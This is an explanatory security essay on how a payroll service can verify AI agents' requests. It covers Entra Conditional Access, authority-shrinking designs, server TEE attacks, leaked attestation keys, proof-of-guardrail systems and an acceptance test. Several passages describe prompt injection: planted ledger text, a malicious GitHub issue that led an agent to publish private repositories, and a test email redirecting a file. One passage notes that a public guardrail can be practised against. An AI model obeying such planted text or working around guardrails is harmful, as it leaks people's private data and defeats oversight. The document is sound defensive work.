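The figure of 0.5 depends heavily on the two checks being independent. Suppose all 5 requests that pass the first check come from Toronto through a relay in Lyon. If the first check looks up the source address and the second measures response time, both will test the relay, and all 5 requests will pass. If only 2 of the 5 use the relay, the second check will pass those 2 and an average of 0.3 of the others. Before paying for a second check, the company should ask whether one deception could defeat both. A quote tied to the laptop's connection would complement the address lookup better than another measurement of distance.

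If the service sends all 293 flags from the first check to a manager, about two in three will be false alarms. In *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, Silverlock compares this kind of oversight to Windows User Account Control, which asked people to confirm so many actions that they stopped reading the prompts. Galluzzo similarly warned of "consent exhaustion". Under the finished rule, the service therefore asks the manager only about remote access and unresolved conflicts, and handles the rest itself.

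### Conditional Access for agents in Microsoft Entra

Microsoft Entra, the identity service behind Conditional Access, is a deployed system that makes decisions like these. Before an agent can use a protected service, it has to get an access token from Entra. Conditional Access applies its policies to the token's subject, meaning the person, agent identity or account to which Entra issues the token. The available conditions therefore depend on how the agent signs in:

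| How the agent gets access | Whom the policy covers | Network condition | Device conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| On a person's behalf | The person | Where the person signs in | Those set for the person |
| With its own agent identity | The agent identity | None | None |
| With its own user account, on an endpoint | The agent's account | A compliant network | Operating system, approved devices, and compliance with company policy |
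| With its own user account, directly in a cloud service | The agent's account | None it can satisfy | None it can satisfy |

These options changed quickly during 2026. In January, Farooque (2026), in *Conditional Access for Agent Identities in Microsoft Entra*, listed location conditions and device compliance as unsupported for agents. A copy of Microsoft's *Conditional Access for agent identities* from 5 June still listed blocking as the only control for agents with user accounts. By 13 June, Microsoft also described device and network requirements for such agents running on managed endpoints. In the newest version of the conditions page, as it stood on Microsoft's documentation site for China on 19 November 2026, network, operating-system and device-filter conditions still apply to agents' user accounts only on endpoints. The operating-system condition also relies on unverified information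 such as browser strings.

In its June documentation, Microsoft used "endpoint" to include cloud-hosted virtual machines as well as machines on people's desks. The distinction is about which signals are available, so it doesn't establish where the agent is.

Microsoft's execution-environment condition, still in preview in June, exempts cloud agents from rules that would otherwise block them "with no path to compliance" (*Microsoft Entra Documentation Changes*, 2026). An administrator who uses it is deciding how to treat missing evidence, though they may see it as a compatibility setting. The company would want the block for the payroll file, so it should leave the condition off there.

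Entra can't express the whole payroll rule for an agent's account. In June, its network setting offered "any location" or compliant networks, with no choice of country, so the company would need another check for the EU condition.

When an agent makes a request on a person's behalf, Microsoft says the network condition applies to where the person signs in, not where the agent runs. A clerk who signs in from Lyon satisfies it even if her agent processes the salaries in Virginia. For this kind of token exchange, Okta, another identity provider, evaluates its policy against the service application that requests the new token, not the original user. A company that moves from one product to the other could keep a rule with the same name and get different results.

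Some requests fall outside an administrator's policy. According to Microsoft, a policy for "all users" doesn't include agents' user accounts, and an agent that uses an API key bypasses Conditional Access. A copy of the guidance from 23 November 2026 recommends blocking all agents with their own identities except those the company has approved. Microsoft advises administrators to start such a policy in report-only mode, which shows its effect before it blocks any agents.

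Entra makes its access decision when it issues or refreshes a token. Some services can also react to specific events in between, but otherwise a permission can outlast the circumstances that justified it.

### Following the evidence or shrinking the permission

One response is to keep adjusting permissions as the evidence changes. In the framework that Shajari proposes, a person or organisation sets a ceiling on what an agent may ever do. The agent's authority at a given moment is whatever part of the ceiling the current evidence justifies:

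$$A_{\text{eff}}(t) = F(A,\ X_t,\ E_t^*,\ C_t,\ P), \qquad A_{\text{eff}}(t) \preceq A.$$

Here $A$ is the ceiling, $X_t$ is the current state of the agent and its surroundings, $E_t^*$ is the evidence that is valid and applicable, $C_t$ is the set of claims this evidence supports, and $P$ is the policy. The symbol $\preceq$ means "no more permissive in any respect".

An agent's authority can shrink even if the agent hasn't changed. Shajari's example is a trading agent tested under certain market conditions. If a severe disruption takes the market outside those conditions, the tests no longer apply, and the policy may lower the agent's trading limits or require a person's approval. New evidence can restore the authority, up to the ceiling.

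Each change of authority also advances a version number, called an epoch. Suppose the service approves a payroll export in epoch 41 and queues it for the night. That afternoon the verifier reports vulnerable firmware on the laptop, the policy withdraws the permission, and the epoch becomes 42. When the export reaches the front of the queue, the service rejects the approval from epoch 41 and requires a new decision, whereas an ordinary token that hadn't expired might have let the export through.

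Shajari tested the idea by running scenarios on one trading prototype, which rejected outdated actions before they reached a simulated broker. This shows that software can implement the mechanism, but not that the mechanism prevents harm in payroll or anywhere else. It also works only if somebody notices the change.

Frequent checks also make it more likely that an honest session will be wrongly flagged. With a 2% rate of wrong flags and ten independent checks in a session, about 18% of honest sessions would get at least one wrong flag. The real figure is probably lower because honest errors tend to affect the same people repeatedly, but those people would find the checks very frustrating.

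Silverlock instead proposes limiting what the agent can do, so that there is less to judge. The operator defines in advance what a task needs, and each run gets a short-lived credential for that task only. The harness and the network block everything else. The "Trust Ratchet" then removes further capabilities as the agent reads sensitive data, and they don't return until someone authorises a new task.

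In Silverlock's example, a finance agent compares a payment processor's report with two ledgers and posts a summary to a company channel. It may also contact the processor's support desk. When the agent fetches the report, the harness withholds it until every enforcement point confirms that the routes to the processor and the support desk are closed. Later, the agent reads planted text in a ledger with an instruction to attach the account history to a support case. It tries but fails because that route is closed. It can't put the history in the summary either, since the summary can contain only a status and some totals.

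This protection works without recognising the planted text or judging the agent's intentions, but only if nothing can bypass the harness and network. Silverlock also acknowledges that data could leak if someone compromises an approved destination, and that broad restrictions will block harmless work. How to handle an agent that serves several people with different permissions remains unsolved.

The main disagreement is about whether an agent should regain authority during a task. Shajari allows it when the evidence improves, which suits a trading agent that runs all day through changing conditions. Silverlock forbids it, because an agent that has read the salaries still has them in its context even if the next attestation result is good. Silverlock's argument seems stronger for the payroll file, but restoring authority is sensible when a laptop failed a check because its verifier was briefly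 offline.

An outside service still needs context evidence when the permission is made smaller. The finance department's company can see whether its own harness enforces the limits, but the payroll service has to take the company's word for it unless the harness is part of the software that the machine attests. Cloudflare sells network services that can enforce such limits, so it also has a commercial reason to prefer smaller permissions.

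But the payroll service can offer a narrower action. If the finance agent exports the file each month only so that the company can pay its staff, the service could send the payments straight to the company's bank and return a reference number to the agent. If the agent's claimed location were false, only the reference number would be exposed, not everyone's salary. The company would also no longer have to worry about where the file goes after the download. It might still need the full file for an audit once or twice a year, which is rare enough for the payroll manager to examine every request.

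## Testing the weaknesses that remain

The strongest rows of the payroll rule depend on signatures and measurements. Even when a signature is valid and a measurement matches, the conclusion can be wrong, because both depend on assumptions that the payroll service can't check when a request arrives. These assumptions are that the hardware keeps its keys secret, that somebody knows what the approved software does, and that the software behaves as its approvers expected.

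### Physical attacks on server hardware

In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks on the TEEs in server processors. Each used an interposer, a small piece of hardware placed between the processor and its memory. A TEE encrypts the data it keeps in memory, but *TEE Anchor* explains that current server processors always encrypt the same data at the same address to the same ciphertext. Someone with access to the memory can learn from this repetition.

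Battering RAM, from KU Leuven and the University of Birmingham, extracted protected data from Intel and AMD servers with a module that cost less than €50, according to KU Leuven. WireTap, from Georgia Tech and Purdue University, extracted an attestation key from an Intel server. The Hacker News (2025) reports that WireTap's equipment cost about $1,000 and describes it as mainly an attack on confidentiality, while Battering RAM mostly affects integrity. The distinction matters little for a payroll service, because anyone who holds an attestation key can sign false reports with it.

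In *TEE.fail*, the WireTap researchers (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) extended their work to newer memory. They report extracting attestation keys from Intel machines with fully up-to-date status and signing reports for software that ran without any TEE protection. They also extracted signing keys from a protected virtual machine on a recent AMD processor, and passed Nvidia's GPU attestation with a report from a different computer. *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, a post by an engineer who works on such systems, adds that one forged Intel report contained nonsensical measurements and still verified at the highest trust level. Comparing those measurements with reference values would have exposed the forgery, but a forger can just as easily fill in the expected values.

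All three attacks require access to the server's motherboard. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) quotes an account saying that TEE.fail also requires control of the operating system's kernel and takes three minutes. The engineer's post says it takes about 15 minutes.

The manufacturers replied that they had never promised protection against physical attacks. Intel called WireTap and Battering RAM out of scope and did not plan to list them in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. It advised relying parties to understand how well the machines they trust are physically protected. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) also treats such attacks as out of scope. AMD's *SEV-SNP Physical Memory Aliasing* and *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) both rule out mitigations for the same reason. Nvidia excludes physical attacks too, according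 to Wombatech (2025). SecurityWeek reports that the WireTap team's suggestions include memory encryption that doesn't always turn the same data into the same ciphertext. But Chuang and colleagues say Intel has indicated that it can't update existing processors to do this, so the weakness will probably last as long as the machines do.

Attacks published in 2026 weaken the idea that restricting physical access to servers is enough. Tom's Hardware describes Fabricked, which lets a malicious cloud host read and change the memory of protected virtual machines on AMD servers and forge their attestation reports, without physical access. In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated*, Shen and Qin (2026) extracted the root secret from which AMD's Milan generation of server processors derives its attestation keys. Their attack used only software but required full control of the host and its firmware. AMD acknowledged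 the first of the two flaws they used and issued a security notice about it.

AMD doesn't always refuse to fix out-of-scope problems. Its *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* (2026) covers a different flaw that requires physical access. AMD considers this flaw outside the threat model but released mitigations anyway.

### When the operator owns the machine

The manufacturers' position is reasonable for a hospital that rents a server and worries about a dishonest administrator. The provider's guards and locked cages keep strangers away from the motherboard, and an employee who installs an interposer risks being caught.

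A relying party that suspects the operator can't count on the protections that make the attack difficult in a data centre. An operator who owns the server already controls the kernel and can work on the machine in private for as long as necessary. Chuang and colleagues found this problem in blockchain networks that admitted any machine with a valid attestation report, wherever it was.

How much a weakness matters depends on what a false report is worth. Nobody would spend $1,000 on faking a report to look up pay dates, but a dishonest operator might do it to get a competitor's customer records. In the payroll case, the finance department's server is in a rented data centre in Frankfurt, where a clerk can't get to the hardware. A server under a desk in the finance office would deserve less trust, even with an identical report.

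A forged report looks normal in the payroll service's log because the signature is valid, the reported firmware is current and the measurements match. Detecting the forgery requires some other evidence, such as a processor identifier that isn't in the company's register.

*TEE Anchor* proposes making that comparison part of every check. The organisation that keeps a machine signs a certificate containing the processor's unique identifier, and the verifier confirms that the attestation report leads to the same identifier. If someone extracts a key from their own server, the manufacturer's certificate still ties that key to that server's processor, which the organisation hasn't certified. In tests on Intel machines, the extra check took about 5 milliseconds. Intel has a similar mechanism, called Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its own processors.

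The certificate is only as reliable as the organisation's physical security, and *TEE Anchor* explicitly leaves attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines out of its threat model. The certificate also helps only if the organisation is not the party suspected of lying. The payroll service can learn from a cloud provider's certificate that a third party has custody of the Frankfurt server, but it learns nothing more from a certificate that an unknown operator signs for its own server.

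### Leaked keys and revocation

An attestation key that leaves its device can be used to sign reports anywhere. A leaked phone key can affect more than one device because many older Android phones share a key with a large batch of others, sometimes as many as 100,000. The sharing is meant to stop services from using attestation keys to track people. Some of these keys have leaked and circulated online, and software with a leaked key can pass as a genuine phone from that batch.

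A server that checks an Android certificate chain has to consult Google's list of revoked attestation certificates, because the signatures in the chain stay valid after a certificate is revoked. When a batch of phones shares a key, revoking it also stops the uncompromised phones from passing the check. Newer phones can download short-lived certificates for their own keys, so a leaked key affects fewer people and its certificate expires sooner.

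Revocation starts only when somebody notices the leak. The manufacturer must then receive a report and update its records, which may take time. *TEE Anchor* points out that an organisation with its own list of machines can act at once. In the paper's tests, checking the organisation's revocation list added less than a millisecond.

The payroll service also has to download the list often. If it did so only once a day, a revoked machine could keep its access for about 24 hours, even though the payroll rule limits attestation results to 60 seconds.

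Updating firmware is normally another way for a service to recover from a stolen attestation key. AMD processors derive a different key for each firmware version, so someone who steals an old key can't sign as an updated machine. But the root secret that Shen and Qin extracted lets an attacker derive the keys for every version, including updates the machine never installed. Requiring the latest firmware therefore doesn't exclude a forged report from a Milan processor. The verifier would have to reject all Milan processors or accept only machines held by someone it trusts.

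Version numbers can also mislead. For the flaw it disclosed in August 2026, AMD lists a bit of platform information alongside each mitigated firmware version, and notes that one update for Milan left the boot loader's version number unchanged. A verifier that checks only that number could fail to distinguish mitigated machines from unmitigated ones.

### Genuine software with a misled agent

Even if no key has leaked, an agent can do something its operator never wanted. Ganesan reviews a 2025 incident in which someone posted a malicious issue, a kind of public bug report, on the code-hosting site GitHub. An agent read the issue, then read its user's private repositories and published their contents. Its access token covered every repository the user could reach. Nothing in this account suggests that anyone had altered the agent's software, so attesting it would not have prevented the leak.

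*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) explains the limit using a trusted computer that can certify that an output came from running a particular program on a particular input. The computer can also certify that the program fetched a weather report from a particular website, but not that the report is right. Similarly, if the finance agent obeyed text planted in an email, the certificate would still be correct, because the email really was the agent's input.

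An operator can add a guardrail, software that checks an agent's inputs, actions or outputs and blocks those that break a rule. But the payroll service would have to rely on the operator's claim that the guardrail is running.

*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to prove such a claim. A published wrapper program contains the guardrail and controls all of the agent's inputs and outputs. The wrapper starts inside an isolated environment. The environment measures the wrapper, which then loads the developer's private agent. For each response, the environment signs the wrapper's measurement and a hash of the input and response. Anyone with the wrapper's source code can calculate the expected measurement and check the signature, without seeing how the agent works.

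The researchers tested this with OpenClaw agents on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves. They changed the guardrail's code in 10 trials, a byte of the attestation in 100, and the response in another 100. Verification detected every change. Running inside the enclave made responses and guardrail checks about 25% to 38% slower, and producing an attestation took another tenth of a second. The server cost 18.5 times as much per hour as a small ordinary one that could run the same agent.

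These results are good evidence that the implementation detects tampering, but they don't show that the guardrail makes good decisions. In the researchers' separate test of this, Llama Guard 3, a model that classifies unsafe content, found only 54% of the unsafe examples, and 41% of the examples it flagged were safe. A valid proof could therefore accompany a response that the guardrail should have blocked. The guardrail is also public, so a dishonest developer can practise against a copy until unsafe content gets through.

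The proof also leaves out the guardrail model and the agent. Llama Guard ran on an outside service, so the attestation covered only the code that called it. The enclave didn't measure the agent either. If a flaw in the wrapper let the agent run commands inside the enclave, the agent might bypass the guardrail without changing the measurement. Jin and colleagues suggest limiting the private part to prompts, which the enclave can't execute as a program.

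A fixed limit on where data can go, like the closed routes in Silverlock's design, would be more useful for the payroll file than a classifier. If the wrapper lets the agent send data only to the company's own storage, a tester can try every kind of connection the wrapper offers, and the attestation gives the payroll service evidence that the limit is in force.

### Code that the verifier doesn't know

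A wrapper also helps with proprietary agents. A verifier can hash a commercial agent to confirm that it is an unmodified copy of release 4.2, but if only the developer has read the source code, nobody else knows whether that release uploads the files it opens.

Publishing the source code helps only if people can connect it to the running program. They can do this with a reproducible build, in which everyone who compiles the same source gets an identical file and therefore an identical hash. The post *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs* describes how large cloud providers fall short. Google signs the measurements of its virtual-machine firmware and publishes the compiled files, but not their source. Microsoft has published the source of a comparable layer, but outsiders can't confirm that the running copy came from it. In both cases a customer can learn which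 file the provider intended to run, but not everything that file does.

An independent reviewer could read the developer's code in confidence and sign the hashes of releases that pass. The payroll service would then rely on the reviewer, which is reasonable if the reviewer doesn't depend on the developer for most of its income. But agents change quickly. If a developer publishes a release every week and a review takes two weeks, the newest approved release is always at least two weeks old and may lack a security fix. A small wrapper that rarely changes takes less work to review, but reviewing only the wrapper is enough only if it confines the agent.

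### Who gets refused and who decides

These checks also block people who have done nothing wrong. GrapheneOS is a version of Android with extra security features, but Google hasn't certified it. A phone that runs it can have a locked bootloader and current patches and still not qualify for Google's device label. Certified phones can get that label without recent updates. A verifier may also reject home-built computers and machines from small manufacturers if it has no reference values for them.

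A service that requires attestation gives a few companies influence over who can use it. Apple, Google, Intel and AMD operate the certificate authorities that identify their hardware as genuine, and only Amazon can sign a Nitro attestation. The response to the physical attacks concentrated this influence further. According to the engineer's post, every blockchain network that published a response either already had admission controls beyond attestation or added them afterwards. Some networks now favour machines in large clouds, because a cloud provider can vouch for the machines' physical custody.

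A reader of the post objected that it was arguing "TEE doesn't work, we should just trust GCE/Azure/AWS". The author replied that attestation covers software but doesn't prove who has physical custody of the machine, so a provider that guards the machine fills that gap. The author conceded that governments can still compel a provider to help, possibly in secret. This matters to a company that keeps salary data in the EU but rents its server from an American provider, because the provider is subject to American law wherever the server is.

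Defenders of attestation can also point out that the relying party chooses which systems to accept. Android's key attestation can identify a locked phone whose owner has installed another system, so a service that wants to admit GrapheneOS can add GrapheneOS's signing keys to an approved list. *TEE Anchor* lets any organisation vouch for its machines, though it still needs the processor manufacturer's certificate. A service that can't check anything may refuse all agents, which would exclude far more people.

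This reply is convincing for the payroll service, because the company supplies its staff with laptops that pass. It is weaker for a bank or a government website that people can't easily avoid. Such a service can accept other systems, but each one takes work to support, and its staff may decide that a small group of users doesn't justify the work. Offering those users a narrower action or a person's approval would be fairer than refusing them outright.

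### An acceptance test for the payroll check

Before the company relies on the finished rule, IT should test it with requests whose correct outcomes are already known. The test needs a payroll file with invented employees, a few enrolled laptops, and permission from the payroll service to turn off parts of the check. Except where noted in the table, each request is for the full file and meets every other condition.

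| Case | Expected result | Log entry that shows a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary request: an enrolled laptop in the Lyon office | Permit without approval | A refusal or a request for approval |
| Stale report: yesterday's attestation report | Ask for a new one, then refuse if the old one arrives again | A permit with evidence more than 60 seconds old |
| Another session: a fresh report from a different connection | Refuse and alert IT | A permit in which the report and the connection have different exporter values |
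| Missing signal: IT switches the verifier off | Ask once more, refuse, and record "unknown" | A permit with an empty attestation result, or an outage recorded as a failed check |
| Conflicting locations: over remote access, one database returns France and another Switzerland | Ask the payroll manager and show both countries | A permit with no approver, or a prompt that showed one country |
| Revoked key: IT revokes a test laptop, then uses it | Refuse and alert IT | A permit dated after the revocation and the agreed delay |
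| Unknown code: an agent build that isn't on the approved list | Refuse and alert IT | A permit with a measurement that has no matching reference value |
| Honest traveller in the EU: a clerk in Madrid uses remote access | Ask the manager, then permit | A refusal, or a permit with no approver |
| Honest traveller outside the EU: a clerk in Toronto uses remote access | Offer totals, explain why, and raise no alert | A permit for the full file, or a security alert about the clerk |
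| Planted text: a test email tells the agent to send the file to a second test address | The service permits the export, and the company's guardrail blocks the second transfer | A delivery in the second address's log |

The test cases for the ordinary request and the travellers are as important as the attacks, because a check that refused everyone would pass most of the other cases. The fault would then go unnoticed until the check refused payroll staff on the last day of the month.

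The planted-text case needs a log outside the payroll service because the export should look normal in the service's own log. If the file reaches the second address, the context check has worked and the control on the agent has failed.

These comparisons require the log to record the expected and observed value for each condition, the signer, the time of the evidence, the policy version and the decision. If the log recorded only "permitted", several failures would look like successes. The log can store hashes or coarse categories in place of exact values that would reveal employees' locations.

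IT also needs to know that nobody has removed an entry from the records. In Ganesan's proposed system, the authenticator records every signature it grants or refuses, and each record includes a hash of the previous one. The agent can't sign these records. Every signed request also carries the latest hash, so the payroll service would have its own copy to compare with the company's records. An administrator could still stop the authenticator, but this would leave a visible gap.

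Some cases need repeating. A comparison of two hashes should give the same answer every time, so a handful of runs is enough to find a programming mistake. Location lookups and anything that depends on timing can fail occasionally. If a check passes $n$ independent trials without a failure, the highest failure rate still consistent with that result, at 95% confidence, is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n}.$$

That is about 26% after 10 trials and 3% after 100. Ten clean runs of a location check therefore leave a lot of doubt.

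The company can't realistically extract a key from its own server for the test, but it can simulate the result. IT can enrol a test key that exists only in software, copy it to a second machine on a distant network, and send requests from both machines at the same time under the same machine identity. The service should refuse both requests and alert IT. If it permits both, it doesn't detect copied keys. IT must remove the test key from the register afterwards, because anyone who finds a copy could otherwise pass as an enrolled laptop.
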